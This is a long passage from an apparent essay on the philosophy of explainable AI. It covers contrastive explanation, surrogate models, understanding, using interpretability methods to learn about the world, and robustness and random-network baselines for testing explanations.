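A why-question has a topic, which is the fact that somebody wants explained. It has a contrast class, which is the set of alternatives she has in mind, and a relevance relation, which determines what kind of thing counts as a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the form of an answer as

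P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A,

where P is the topic, X is the contrast class, and A bears the relevance relation to both.

Van Fraassen's example is "Why is this conductor warped?" The questioner may be comparing it with another conductor that is straight, or with the same conductor last week. She may want to know what bent it, or what purpose the bend serves in a power station. A good answer is true, makes the warping more probable relative to the alternatives, and does so better than other available answers.

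Questions also have presuppositions. In the theory of questions that van Fraassen adopts, a presupposition is anything implied by every direct answer, and a reply that denies a presupposition is called a correction. "Did you wear the black hat or the white one?" presupposes that you wore one of them. XAI methods often produce a direct answer when a correction is needed. For example, guided backpropagation still drew the bird for a randomised network, although the correct reply was that the network no longer recognised anything.

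In the two-feature model, the feature that answers the question depends on the contrast. The usual patient has x1 = −2 and x2 = 3, and the model outputs 1. Suppose somebody asks why it output 1 rather than −1, its output for another patient.

| The other patient (x1, x2) | Difference in x1 | Difference in x2 | Why 1 and not −1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1) | 0 | +2 | Because of x2 |
| (−4, 3) | +2 | 0 | Because of x1 |
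| (−3, 2) | +1 | +1 | Because of both equally |
| (2, −3) | −4 | +6 | Because of x2, in spite of x1 |

All four answers are correct, and each of the other patients really occurs. The marginal Shapley scores of −2 and 3 are answers to a similar question, but about a patient with the average values, 0 and 0, who can't occur. Few users who see those scores would know that they depend on this comparison.

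The requirement that an answer raise the probability of the topic gives the same result. If someone already knows x1, learning x2 settles the output, and vice versa.

People disagree about whether suppressors deserve a score partly because they use different relevance relations without stating them. Some count anything that contributes to the model's output as a reason, while others count only evidence about the patient's condition.

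### What people ask for

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research in philosophy and psychology, reports that people ask contrastive questions in daily life, even when they don't state the alternative. Miller imagines a program that identifies insects and spiders from pictures. Someone who asks why it labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle" needs to hear that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. Most of the other features the program used are irrelevant to that question.

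Miller also found that explanations are selective. People rarely expect a complete list of causes. They pick one or two, and their choice is biased, for example towards unusual causes over normal ones. Finally, explanations are social. They are part of a conversation, and a good explainer considers what the other person already believes.

These findings describe the explanations people give and accept, which may be incorrect. Páez complains that such work tends to study how people use the word "explanation" without much concern for how they ought to use it. Selectivity is also easy to abuse. If twenty factors contributed to a loan refusal, a bank could truthfully mention only the two that embarrass it least.

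In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the philosopher Carlos Zednik connects the questions to different kinds of fact about a system, using three levels of analysis that David Marr developed for the study of vision. The computational level covers what a system does and why, the algorithmic level covers how it does it, and the implementation level covers where in the system each step happens. A loan applicant mostly needs an answer at the computational level, while a developer who has to repair the model needs to know how and where it goes wrong. Each level has its own kind of answer, which narrows down the relevance relation but leaves the contrast open, so the applicant still has to specify whose approval she is comparing her refusal with.

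### Does anything explain anything?

Van Fraassen used his theory to reinterpret the problem of the flagpole and its shadow. In his story, a French nobleman's tower casts its shadow over the terrace at teatime. The nobleman explains the length of the shadow by the height of the tower, which he built 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old that year. A housemaid says instead that the nobleman had killed a woman he loved and vowed that the shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high. In her account, the length of the shadow seems to explain the height of the tower, so the direction of explanation would depend on the context.

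Critics answered that the nobleman's wish for a long shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the tower. This seems right, and it applies to trained models too. Errors on the training examples determined the weight on X2 when the model was trained last year, so the correct outputs that the weight produces today can't explain it.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected more generally that van Fraassen places no limits on the relevance relation, so one can invent a relation that connects any two true statements. For example, one could define "astral influence" so that the positions of the stars and planets at the moment of someone's death explain why he died then. Salmon and Kitcher (1997), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, argue that van Fraassen would still face the traditional problems of explanation if he added limits to prevent this.

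Van Fraassen's defenders can reply that the context includes accepted science, which excludes astral influence. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, likewise thinks that the objection misunderstands the role of context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reply gives little guidance when scientists disagree about whether a theory explains something. XAI is in this position because its researchers disagree about what makes an input relevant to an output. If someone defined a pixel as relevant when it lies on an edge, an edge detector would count as an explanation method.

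Several proposals in XAI make the relevance relation explicit. Harish Naik and György Turán (2020) have the user specify it in advance, and an explanation method must meet that specification. For a network of probabilities, for instance, the user might request arguments for and against a conclusion. *GFGE* (Zhong 2026) describes a general scheme for recording the question, the audience, and the evidence and assumptions behind each claim in an explanation. Such records would have exposed the hidden comparison in the Shapley scores. But a user can specify a bad relation, and Zhong accepts that fitting a method into the scheme doesn't establish that its explanations are faithful.

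Woodward's idea of intervention limits what can count as relevant. An input is relevant only if changing it would change the output, and neither the stars nor the edge detector meets this requirement. The user still chooses which output to ask about and what to compare it with, but the model then determines the answer. Traditional theories can accept this much dependence on context, because the context only specifies what needs explaining.

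### A scientific theory of one model

Van Fraassen's account of explanation is part of his wider view of science, constructive empiricism. On this view, science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning correct about everything observable. A scientist can accept a theory without believing its claims about unobservable things such as electrons. A theory's ability to explain makes it useful but is not evidence that it is true.

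Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, propose that every black-box model should have a theory in this sense. At present, developers, users and auditors each apply their own methods to the same model, repeat each other's work and may get incompatible answers. Müller and colleagues would instead keep one record for as long as the model is in use, and answer everybody's questions from it. The record has five components:

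- an observation base, which stores the model's inputs and outputs and any other measurements of its behaviour;
- a hypothesis class, which is a family of simple models that people can follow step by step;
- algorithms for building a surrogate from this family and for revising it;
- a surrogate that agrees with every stored observation; and
- documentation that lets outsiders check and maintain all of this.

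A surrogate passes the test of empirical adequacy only if it agrees with the black box on every stored observation. If it disagrees on even one, it must be revised. This is stricter than usual, since most researchers tolerate some disagreement. But the test covers only the observations so far, and a surrogate that passes may still disagree with the black box on new ones. When several surrogates pass, one may choose among them for convenience, for example by preferring shorter rules.

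Müller and colleagues tried this on a small neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of sea snail, into three classes by age. The network uses seven measurements of each animal and classifies 64% of the validation data correctly. The surrogate is a set of rules called boxes. Each box sets upper and lower limits on a few measurements and assigns a class to every animal within them.

The algorithm, CoBoT, takes one animal at a time. It runs the network, and then runs LIME to find up to three measurements that count most in favour of the network's output. It looks for a box that uses exactly those measurements and contains the animal. There are three ways this can fail:

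- No box uses this combination of measurements yet. CoBoT creates one that contains only the new animal.
- Boxes exist for this combination, but the animal lies outside them all. CoBoT extends a box of the right class if this causes no conflict, and otherwise creates a new one.
- The animal lies in a box of the wrong class. CoBoT dissolves the box and regroups the animals in it.

Two animals may also match on all the chosen measurements while the network puts them in different classes. No box could separate them, so CoBoT allows one more measurement per rule and rebuilds the whole surrogate. If this doesn't help, the people who maintain the record have to change which measurements it includes.

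CoBoT processed 4,177 animals and revised the surrogate for 187 of them (4.5%). No rule used more than three measurements. The final surrogate had 20 boxes, which used 16 different combinations of measurements, and it assigned every animal the same class as the network did. A user who asks why an animal got its class receives the box that contains the animal. A user who asks what would have to differ for the animal to get another class also receives the nearest box of a different class that uses the same measurements.

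Much of the impressive compression of 4,177 outputs into 20 rules probably comes from LIME. With 20 boxes and 16 combinations, at least 12 of the combinations have only one box and therefore one class. For these, the measurements LIME chose are enough to identify the class, and the limits of the box only record the range of values seen so far. Müller and colleagues noticed that many combinations go with one class, and took this as a sign that the choice of measurements separates the classes. But LIME chose the measurements after receiving the network's output, so the choice may simply reflect that output. Nobody can use these boxes to predict the network's output without running the network first. The contrastive question also has no answer for a combination with one box, since there is no second box to point to.

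The earlier *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, by Müller, Toborek and colleagues, also required a theory to predict the black box well on new cases. The 2026 version replaces this with a much weaker requirement, a commitment to revise the theory when it fails. A plain list of past cases is always adequate to those cases, and one can always revise it by adding another line, so only the preference for compact, readable rules counts against it.

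The two-feature model shows that a surrogate can agree with every past observation and still give wrong answers to Woodward's what-if questions. A surrogate made of boxes that set limits on both features needs at least eight boxes for the fourteen cases, because any box containing three cases with the same output also contains a case with the other output. One suitable box covers x1 from 3 to 4 and x2 from −3 to −2, with output 1. It contains the two observed cases (4, −3) and (3, −2), and the model outputs 1 for both. If x2 in the second case changes to −3, the box still gives 1, but the model outputs 0.

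Müller and colleagues might reply that a theory shouldn't claim to reveal the model's hidden reasoning. Constructive empiricists have good reason to be this cautious about electrons, but such caution is less obviously appropriate for a network, because anyone with the model file can record its internal values. Under the proposal, the observation base may include measurements other than inputs and outputs. If it included the activity of each layer, the test of adequacy would be close to what Ayonrinde and Jaburi require of a mechanistic explanation.

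### Must a surrogate be wrong?

Most surrogate models don't even match the original model's outputs on past cases. Rudin, who advises using interpretable models instead, thinks this is unavoidable. In a passage Páez quotes, she writes that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be equal to it, and nobody would need the original.

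Rudin adds that a surrogate that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, so people can't trust it in any given case. Her example is COMPAS, the risk-scoring system. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores and concluded that the scores depended on race, even after taking age and criminal history into account. She objects that COMPAS seems to depend on age in a non-linear way. A linear model can't represent that, so ProPublica's may have attributed some of the effect of age to race.

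Her general argument proves less than it seems to. The formula x1 + 3 matches the two-feature model exactly for patients with x2 = 3, though it is not the same model. Describing modular addition as combining rotations gives every correct output but leaves out most of the network's details. An explanation can also make a limited but true claim, such as that a model never receives the applicant's postcode. The argument works best against a simple surrogate for a whole model. If the surrogate matched the model everywhere, one should use it instead of the original, and if it doesn't, it is wrong somewhere. This leaves open whether an explanation can be wrong somewhere and still explain.

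Scientists often rely on false models. In 2019, Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter compared surrogates to scientific models, warning that such a model is useful only to people who know where it is reliable and can mislead everyone else. Páez reports that they concluded XAI shouldn't concentrate on surrogates, because these differ so much from the explanations people give each other. Páez draws the opposite conclusion. An underground map distorts distances and the positions of tunnels, and this helps passengers understand the network, as long as the lines, stations and interchanges are right. Páez borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase "true enough" for models that are nearly true, or false only in ways that don't matter or in cases nobody cares about.

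Will Fleisher develops this defence in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). He argues that surrogates are idealizations, meaning deliberate falsehoods that help understanding. This is his reply to the objection that surrogates offer mere rationalizations, since they work quite differently from the systems they are supposed to explain. The ideal gas model, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. Real molecules have size and do attract each other, but at ordinary pressures this makes little difference to how the gas behaves, and a model that ignores it shows more clearly what does make a difference.

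The defence works if what a surrogate leaves out makes little difference. Suppose training had given the two-feature model weights of 1.001 and 0.999. It would then be false but harmless to say that the model adds the two numbers. "It goes by the sign of x1" is also a simplification, but it omits something essential and gives the wrong output for the usual patient.

A physicist who ignores friction does so deliberately and can add it back, but when an algorithm fits a decision tree to a network, nobody chooses where the tree will be wrong. Researchers can, however, run the tree and the network on as many inputs as they like to find out where they disagree, which is much easier than checking most scientific models. Anyone who presents a surrogate like this tree as an idealization ought to make that comparison and publish the result.

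In *SIDEs* (2024), short for "separating idealization from deceptive explanations", Emily Sullivan proposes judging an explanation by what it is for and whether its distortions contribute to that purpose or defeat it. She agrees with Fleisher that falsehood in itself isn't the problem. Suppose a surrogate for a loan model leaves out the applicant's postcode, which affects only a few decisions. An engineer wanting a rough picture of the model loses very little, but a regulator looking for discrimination has been deceived. By Sullivan's standard, leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations currently fail as idealizations, though she suggests ways to improve them.

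This is a better standard than banning all falsehoods or permitting them generally. It also makes whether a surrogate is acceptable depend on the question, as van Fraassen's theory would suggest. The ProPublica case shows how demanding the standard is. The linear model might have been good enough to predict most scores, but the journalists used it to answer a question about race, and its one false assumption invalidated their answer.

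### Understanding as successful use

Páez denies that deep networks have explanations in Hempel's sense and thinks XAI should aim at understanding instead. A student who has learned that carbon dioxide causes global warming doesn't understand the warming until she sees how the two are connected. Following the philosophers Henk de Regt, Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, Páez measures understanding by what a person can do. Someone understands a system if she can tell what would happen if part of it changed, and how to bring about a result she wants. The ability to repair the system, improve it or exploit its weaknesses is also a sign of understanding.

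This makes understanding a matter of degree, and researchers can test it. Páez cites an experiment in which heatmaps barely helped people predict an image classifier's output for new pictures. He also cites a survey in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included user studies. He prefers surrogates for the whole model, such as short decision trees, because, unlike heatmaps, they show how features work together.

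Understanding in this sense doesn't require a true explanation. Páez gives the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to find out why a bridge collapsed. The theory is strictly false, but it would be absurd to deny that she understands the collapse. Her conclusions about the bridge do have to be right, though. Similarly, a surrogate may be false about a network's inner workings, but a user who relies on it must get correct answers to her what-if questions. When the questions are about inputs, anyone with access to the network can check the answers by running it.

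One of Páez's examples doesn't support him. He presents a short list of if-then rules for predicting strokes as a simple surrogate that doctors can use. But its makers, who include Rudin, trained it on medical data to predict strokes directly, not to imitate a black box. It performed about as well as some opaque methods, which is evidence for Rudin's advice to avoid black boxes altogether.

Páez also distinguishes understanding how a system works from a merely functional understanding, which connects inputs to outputs and ignores everything between. He thinks people who settle for functional understanding treat the model as an oracle. They won't know whether it will keep working when the data change, or whom to blame when it fails. These are good reasons to want more, but they count against his own solution. A decision tree fitted to a network's inputs and outputs contains no more information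 about the network's internal workings than LIME does. The tree covers more cases, but its branches needn't correspond to anything in the network.

Someone can also use a model successfully while seriously misunderstanding it. A doctor might know that the two-feature model adds x1 and x2, but believe that they are two independent tests for the same disease. She could still correctly predict every output and how it would change if she entered different numbers. On Ylikoski's view, which Páez quotes with approval, we judge people's understanding by their performance and not by guessing at what is in their heads, so she would count as fully understanding the model.

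Then the hospital buys a better instrument, and X1 no longer contains the disturbance. The doctor expects the model to do at least as well as before, since one of her two tests has improved. But X1 is now equal to Y, so the model outputs Y + X2, which equals Y in only one case out of seven. Someone who knew what X2 was for would have removed it. Páez could answer that coping with a new instrument is one more use of the model, and that the doctor fails at it. But then nobody can test her understanding without first deciding whether she has to answer questions only about the model or also about the measurements it receives.

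## Explaining the model and explaining the world

The doctor who mistook x1 and x2 for two tests of one disease was right about the model but drew a false conclusion about her patients. People who use XAI may want to explain why a model gave an output or why the phenomenon it predicts occurs, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose Y = 1 means that a patient is ill. The two-feature model outputs 1 for the usual patient because it adds −2 and 3, but this doesn't explain why he is ill, since he was ill before anyone took the measurements.

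*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) cites recent studies in fields from neuroscience to economics that apply post-hoc methods to a predictive model in the hope of learning about what it predicts. It isn't obvious that we can learn about the world this way.

### What a network has learned

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, think XAI can help explain the world, provided we understand XAI broadly. In the narrow sense, XAI explains how an AI system works. In the broad sense, it includes methods that reveal which patterns in the data a model exploits, since these patterns may point to the real-world reasons for the model's success.

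Their example comes from particle physics, where researchers train networks to distinguish signals from background data. One team gave a network additional quantities that physicists derive from known laws, and its performance hardly improved. Another team used a statistical method called data planing to remove the information about such quantities from the data, and performance collapsed. The collapse suggests that the quantities are useful for the task. Adding them probably made little difference because the networks were already computing them from the raw data, though the experiments didn't show how.

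Data planing is therefore XAI only in the broad sense. The information bottleneck framework, a theory of how networks learn to generalise, is XAI only in the narrow sense, because it doesn't show what a network has found. LIME can be XAI in both senses. Its scores help people understand a classifier's decisions in a familiar field, and in a poorly understood field they might reveal a pattern that suggests a mechanism.

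Data planing is limited as a way to learn about the world because the physicists had to know what information to remove. Boge and Mosig accept that XAI doesn't explain phenomena on its own. Scientists have to combine its output with background knowledge to form a hypothesis, and then test it.

### Is opacity the obstacle?

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that scientists can use a model to understand a phenomenon without understanding the model very well. The main obstacle is link uncertainty, her term for a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

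She compares neural networks with Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. In the model, two kinds of coin lie on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. By the time no coin moves, the board is segregated. Schelling gave a how-possibly explanation by showing that individual preferences could segregate a city without institutional racism. A how-actually explanation also needs evidence that people really move for this reason, and researchers found limited evidence of this about twenty years later. Whether someone ran the model on a computer or with coins made no difference to the explanation.

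Sullivan says much the same about Deep Patient, a network that learned from the records of over 700,000 patients. It predicts 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia, more accurately than competing models. One of its makers, Joel Dudley, admitted that they don't know how such models work. Deep Patient can't explain why a particular patient became ill, but Sullivan thinks it is a mistake to blame this on opacity. Scientists need evidence that the model has picked out real causes of disease, not just proxies for them.

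The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply, in a passage that Boge and Mosig quote, that Sullivan is right only in a weak sense of "understanding". A network can improve scientists' objectual understanding, their grasp of a subject and the connections within it, including mere correlations. But to understand why something happens, scientists need something close to a correct explanation. Räz and Beisbart argue that opacity matters for this kind of understanding, because researchers don't fully know which features a network uses or how it combines them. They also reject the comparison with Schelling, whose rule can be stated in one sentence however one implements it. A network's rule emerges in training, and nobody can state it briefly.

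Sullivan concedes that a model would explain little if people knew only its inputs and outputs. She relies on saliency maps to provide the further knowledge needed. This is optimistic because some popular kinds of saliency map hardly change when researchers randomise the network's weights.

### AlphaFold predicts shapes without explaining folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Scientists tried for half a century to predict the shape from the sequence before DeepMind's network AlphaFold2 succeeded. It learned from about 170,000 known structures, so excellent evidence connects its predictions to real proteins. But as the science writer Philip Ball pointed out, it finds correlations between sequence and structure and does not explain how folding happens. Boge and Mosig conclude that biologists now understand more about protein shapes, but not why proteins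 fold as they do.

Sullivan could answer that accurate predictions do not establish the link she has in mind. In Schelling's case, the evidence had to show that the causes in the model also operate in real cities. AlphaFold2's link is still weak by this standard, because nobody has shown that its calculations correspond to what happens when a protein folds. But researchers would have to find out what AlphaFold2 calculates before they could show this, so opacity would be an obstacle after all.

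Researchers may not need to understand the whole network, though. Boge and Mosig disagree with Räz and Beisbart on this point, since the physicists learned what their networks had used without learning how the networks worked. Boge and Mosig cite evidence that AlphaFold2 has learned some of the physics behind possible protein shapes. If researchers could extract this from its internal activity, they could rule out some models of how folding works. Another team found that AlphaFold2's confidence in each part of a structure carries information about how flexible that part is. The team had to compare the network's output with computer simulations to establish this, and the simulations, rather than the network's output, could explain the flexibility.

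### Looking for an explanation inside a prediction

Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, examines the problem more systematically. He imagines a scientist who has trained a network and used it successfully but knows little else about it. He asks whether, when the network predicts a thunderstorm, she understands why the storm occurs. The example is realistic, since in 2021 researchers used almost no meteorology to build networks that predicted the weather only slightly less well than a leading conventional model. Newer networks have beaten conventional models.

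Beisbart writes the prediction as an argument:

- The input describes the present weather correctly.
- The weather develops as the network's function f says it does.
- So the output describes the later weather correctly.

He then checks whether the premise about f gives this argument what each of the main theories of explanation requires.

| Theory | What the argument needs | Beisbart's verdict |
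|---|---|---|
| Laws | A law of nature | f is not a known law. It might break down into premises that include one, but the scientist can't tell. |
| Causes | Information about causes | The premise names none. f might depend on causal variables, but she can't tell. |
| Mechanism | A description of the mechanism | There is no straightforward description. f might contain one, but she can't tell. |
| Unification | A pattern of argument that covers many phenomena | There is no sign of one, and most networks have too narrow a range. |

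Beisbart claims only that scientists typically don't know whether networks contain explanations. By contrast, programmers put the Navier–Stokes equations, the laws of fluid motion, into conventional weather simulations, so scientists know the laws are there even if nobody can follow all the calculations. The equations also apply to many other fluids, whereas there is no reason to expect a weather network to predict anything but weather.

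Even if the network contains an explanation, the scientist can't use it. Beisbart compares her to someone who trusts that Berta knows where the party is but doesn't know where it is himself. More evidence that the network predicts correctly wouldn't help the scientist, so Beisbart doubts that link uncertainty, as Sullivan defines it, captures the problem.

One apparent counterexample is a network that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from the orbits of the planets, but its makers had built it to represent forces between pairs of bodies and to obey Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

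He is more positive about running a model many times. Two researchers trained a model on monthly temperatures and on the factors that change how much energy the atmosphere absorbs. The model reproduced global warming only when they included the human contribution, which suggests that human activity is a partial cause. This inference assumes that changing one input doesn't also affect a cause the model leaves out, and that the model tracks the real connection between the inputs and the outcome. Without such assumptions, the inference can go badly wrong, as it would for anyone who took the suppressor X2 for a cause of the disease.

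### A perfect model, perfectly explained

Oh and Jin argue that these problems will remain even as models become more accurate and explanations more faithful. Reliability tests compare the model's predictions with what happens in the world, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model. Neither kind of test compares how the model works with how the phenomenon works.

Their first case is a real one, in which researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. This explanation was faithful, because swapping the markers between images changed the output far more than swapping random patches did. The markers helped only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance on images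 from new hospitals.

More testing exposed that fault, but it can't always do so. Suppose that in every available population, sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones. A network that detects posture and a network that detects disease would then make identical predictions. To tell them apart, researchers would have to deliberately place a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture, which they would think to do only if they already suspected that posture mattered.

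In Oh and Jin's last case, the model is right for every input and uses no misleading features, but it may still reach its answers in a different way from the phenomenon. The two-feature model's success, for example, reveals little about how the disease works. So far, X1 has been a measurement that X2 disturbs, so changing the reading does nothing for the patient. In a different hypothetical disease, X2 is a hormone level relative to normal and X1 is the body's reaction to it, equal to −X2 plus or minus 1 with equal chance. The patient is ill if X1 + X2 is 1 and healthy if it is −1. The same fourteen cases occur with the same probabilities, so the same model is always right and "it adds x1 and x2" is still a perfectly faithful explanation. But a drug that lowered X1 from −2 to −4 would now cure the usual patient.

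If someone builds a model so that its parts must match the causes of the disease, a faithful explanation of the model will also describe those causes. Oh and Jin reply that the builder had to know or assume the causes beforehand, which is the same point Beisbart makes about the planets.

Oh and Jin's argument also applies to ordinary scientific theories. Two theories can make the same predictions but describe different causes, and scientists then need other evidence to choose between them. Oh and Jin accept that careful scientists already look for such evidence before claiming to have found a mechanism.

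They also go slightly too far in saying that even perfect reliability and faithfulness can't establish how a phenomenon is organised, including its counterfactual organisation. A model that correctly predicted the result of every possible treatment would show what the disease depends on, however the model worked internally, and by Woodward's standard that explains something. Validation usually falls short of this because researchers compare predictions with cases they have collected, not with experiments on patients.

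Oh and Jin still allow a model and its explanation to suggest hypotheses. Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* similarly treats machine learning models as highly idealised toy models, which can be useful in science without resembling what they model. But Oh and Jin think even a hypothesis needs some support from outside the model before it should be taken seriously.

### What a doctor needs to know

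The philosopher Alex London argues that medical AI should put accuracy before explanation, since doctors often use treatments that work without knowing why. The history of scurvy partly supports him. James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons were an effective remedy, and the British navy introduced a daily ration in 1797, long before anyone knew about vitamin C. But as Boge and Mosig recount, the remedy kept failing for more than a century because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. Nobody could explain these failures until researchers identified vitamin C in the 1930s, which also led to a cheap synthetic version. A model that predicted scurvy from sailors' diets might have been accurate as long as the lemons were fresh, but even a perfect explanation of how it used "lemons" would not have warned anyone about boiling the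 juice.

Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, want medical explanations to help doctors intervene. They criticise the heatmaps of a breast cancer classifier because these show at best that a region is correlated with the output, not why that region supports the diagnosis. They prefer a pneumonia system that alters a chest X-ray just enough to change its own diagnosis. This shows more clearly what the system responds to, which can help a doctor decide whether to trust it. But the system changes only the X-ray image, so it doesn't show which treatment would help the patient.

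How much doctors need to know about a model may also depend on how much harm a mistake could do. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan argues that when the risk is greater, scientists need both stronger outside evidence for a model and more transparency. This gives opacity a larger role than it had in her 2022 paper. The risk is especially high when researchers want to base a treatment on an explanation of a model. Boge and Mosig warn that if researchers use XAI to infer the features of tumours from medical images, treatments based on those inferences could be useless or harmful.

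## How a proposed explanation is tested

Researchers who use an explanation of a model to infer the features of tumours need a way to find out whether their inference is wrong before anyone designs a treatment. Testing the model on more images of the same kind isn't enough, because a model can be right for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Boge and Mosig argue that any explanation researchers develop with the help of XAI should yield testable predictions, including predictions about new experiments. They follow the philosopher Heather Douglas, who considers an explanation without such predictions scientifically suspect.

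Their warning comes from evolutionary biology. With enough effort, one can invent a story about how almost any trait helped an animal's ancestors survive, even if the trait was merely harmless. Boge and Mosig want biologists to test each evolutionary explanation against further data, though they don't reject such explanations in general. People can invent stories about heatmaps just as easily.

### Evidence that rules out a rival

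A successful prediction is weak support for an explanation if its rivals predicted the same thing. Boge and Mosig borrow an account of this from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach. New evidence E rules out a rival R in favour of a hypothesis H if

- H and R both explain the earlier evidence;
- H and R can't both be true, or accepting one removes the other's power to explain E; and
- H explains E very well, whereas R would have explained the absence of E.

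Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water, and a vital force might have explained the motion. When he saw particles of lifeless material move in the same way, he could rule that explanation out.

Schupbach measures how well H explains E, given the earlier evidence, by

[P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)].

The result is 1 for a perfect explanation, 0 if H is irrelevant to E, and −1 if H would perfectly explain the absence of E.

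The doctor thought that x1 and x2 were two tests for one disease (R), but a colleague might think that X2 corrects X1 (H). Both hypotheses explain why the two-feature model has always been right. With the new instrument, which removes the disturbance from X1, the model gets most patients wrong (E). If R and H are the only hypotheses and were equally likely beforehand, and E had a probability of 0.99 under H and 0.01 under R, then H scores (0.99 − 0.01)/(0.99 + 0.01) = 0.98. If E had been just as probable under R, H would score 0.

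Boge and Mosig describe a real case in which a network classified images of tissue as cancerous or healthy, and a map highlighted certain regions. The network might have recognised tumours there, or it might have responded to bright pixels. To decide between these explanations, the researchers stained tissue with dyes that pathologists use to identify tumours and found that the results were consistent with the highlighted regions. This supports the first explanation of the network's behaviour, but it doesn't explain anything new about cancer.

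Boge and Mosig think a case from drug research meets all their conditions. Some chemical compounds act on two biological targets instead of one. In 2021, Christian Feldmann and colleagues trained models to recognise these compounds and used Shapley values to find which parts of the molecules influenced the predictions. In several cases the highlighted atoms formed a recognisable structure, such as caffeine. The models also misclassified almost all of the few single-target compounds that contained caffeine, which strongly suggests that the models relied on it.

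Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature to find out whether caffeine matters in chemistry as well as in the models. They found an earlier study of different caffeine derivatives that acted on both targets. Boge and Mosig conclude that the only reasonable explanation left is a real connection between caffeine and dual-target behaviour.

By Schupbach's standard, this conclusion is too strong. Chemists who want to affect both targets may tend to start from caffeine, so caffeine would be common among the known dual-target compounds even if many other structures worked equally well. This rival explanation also predicts the earlier study, since its chemists were working with caffeine derivatives. Boge and Mosig suggest a better test, which is to compare a varied group of compounds that contain caffeine with a varied group that don't. Another test is to alter the caffeine part of a molecule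 and see whether the molecule still acts on both targets.

### Agreement between methods

Often no independent experiment is available. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) instead propose testing whether explanations are robust. If methods with different weaknesses give the same result, it is less likely to be due to any one method's weakness.

They begin with each method on its own. Call an input together with its output a case. A robust method must satisfy two rules:

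- If two cases differ by less than ε, their explanations differ by less than δ.
- If two cases differ by more than ε′, their explanations differ by more than δ′.

The researcher chooses the four tolerances to suit the context. Methods that pass and share an explanatory goal must then agree on the same case. They must also explain clearly different cases differently, because their agreement is uninformative if they give the same explanation for every case.

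Popular methods often fail these tests. Adding a constant to the input data changed several kinds of saliency map although the network's predictions stayed the same, which breaks the rule that similar cases should have similar explanations. Rudin also showed two radically different predictions with almost identical saliency maps, although different cases should have different explanations. LIME and SHAP should agree if they have the same goal, but in some studies they rarely did.

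The two-feature model shows that a correct explanation can also break these rules. The gradient gives the scores (1, 1) in all fourteen cases, whether the output is 1 or −1. This breaks the rule about different cases, but the gradient is right because the model responds the same way everywhere. Schuster and Boge allow exceptions where different cases deserve the same explanation, but here every case would have to be an exception. The marginal Shapley scores pass both rules because they always equal the inputs, but they could mislead a doctor about x1.

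Agreement is also easy to produce. Schuster and Boge allow researchers to translate one method's results before comparing them with another's. Multiplying the gradient (1, 1) by the inputs (−2, 3) gives the marginal Shapley scores, so the two methods agree perfectly, but both give credit to the suppressor. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency doesn't ensure correctness, and that researchers still have to find out how strongly passing these tests correlates with correctness.

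### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. In a standard analysis, activity in parts of the salmon's brain appeared related to the task because the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. If an analyst tests 1,000 places in a brain and accepts any result that chance would produce 5% of the time, about 50 places will pass even if none of them responds to the task.

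*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same thing happening in AI. Its example is BERT, a language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. This network's internal activity on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe trained on that activity predicted the sentiment with some success. The paper lists saliency maps, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction among the methods that have produced plausible explanations of random networks.

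Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove the weak correlations in the random network, but it wouldn't explain why probes do well on that network. They succeed partly because a random network still passes on information about its input. Each word has its own list of random numbers, so a probe can learn that the numbers for "dreadful" usually appear in negative reviews.

The paper proposes comparing a trained network with many randomised copies of it instead of with random guessing. The chance of getting a result at least as good from a random network is estimated as

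p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. The comparison changed the results of three experiments considerably.

| What the probe predicted | Model | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | No layer was reliably better, though all beat guessing |
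| Parts of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers were reliably better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | The final layers were reliably better |

In the experiment on places, the researchers kept the trained numbers for each word and randomised only the later layers. Those numbers alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. A researcher who compared the probe only with guessing might have credited the later layers with most of that 45%.

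The sentiment result shows that the probe's accuracy isn't good evidence of what BERT learned. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because a network can learn something useful that a probe on its average activity fails to distinguish from the information in individual words.

### An explanation as an estimate

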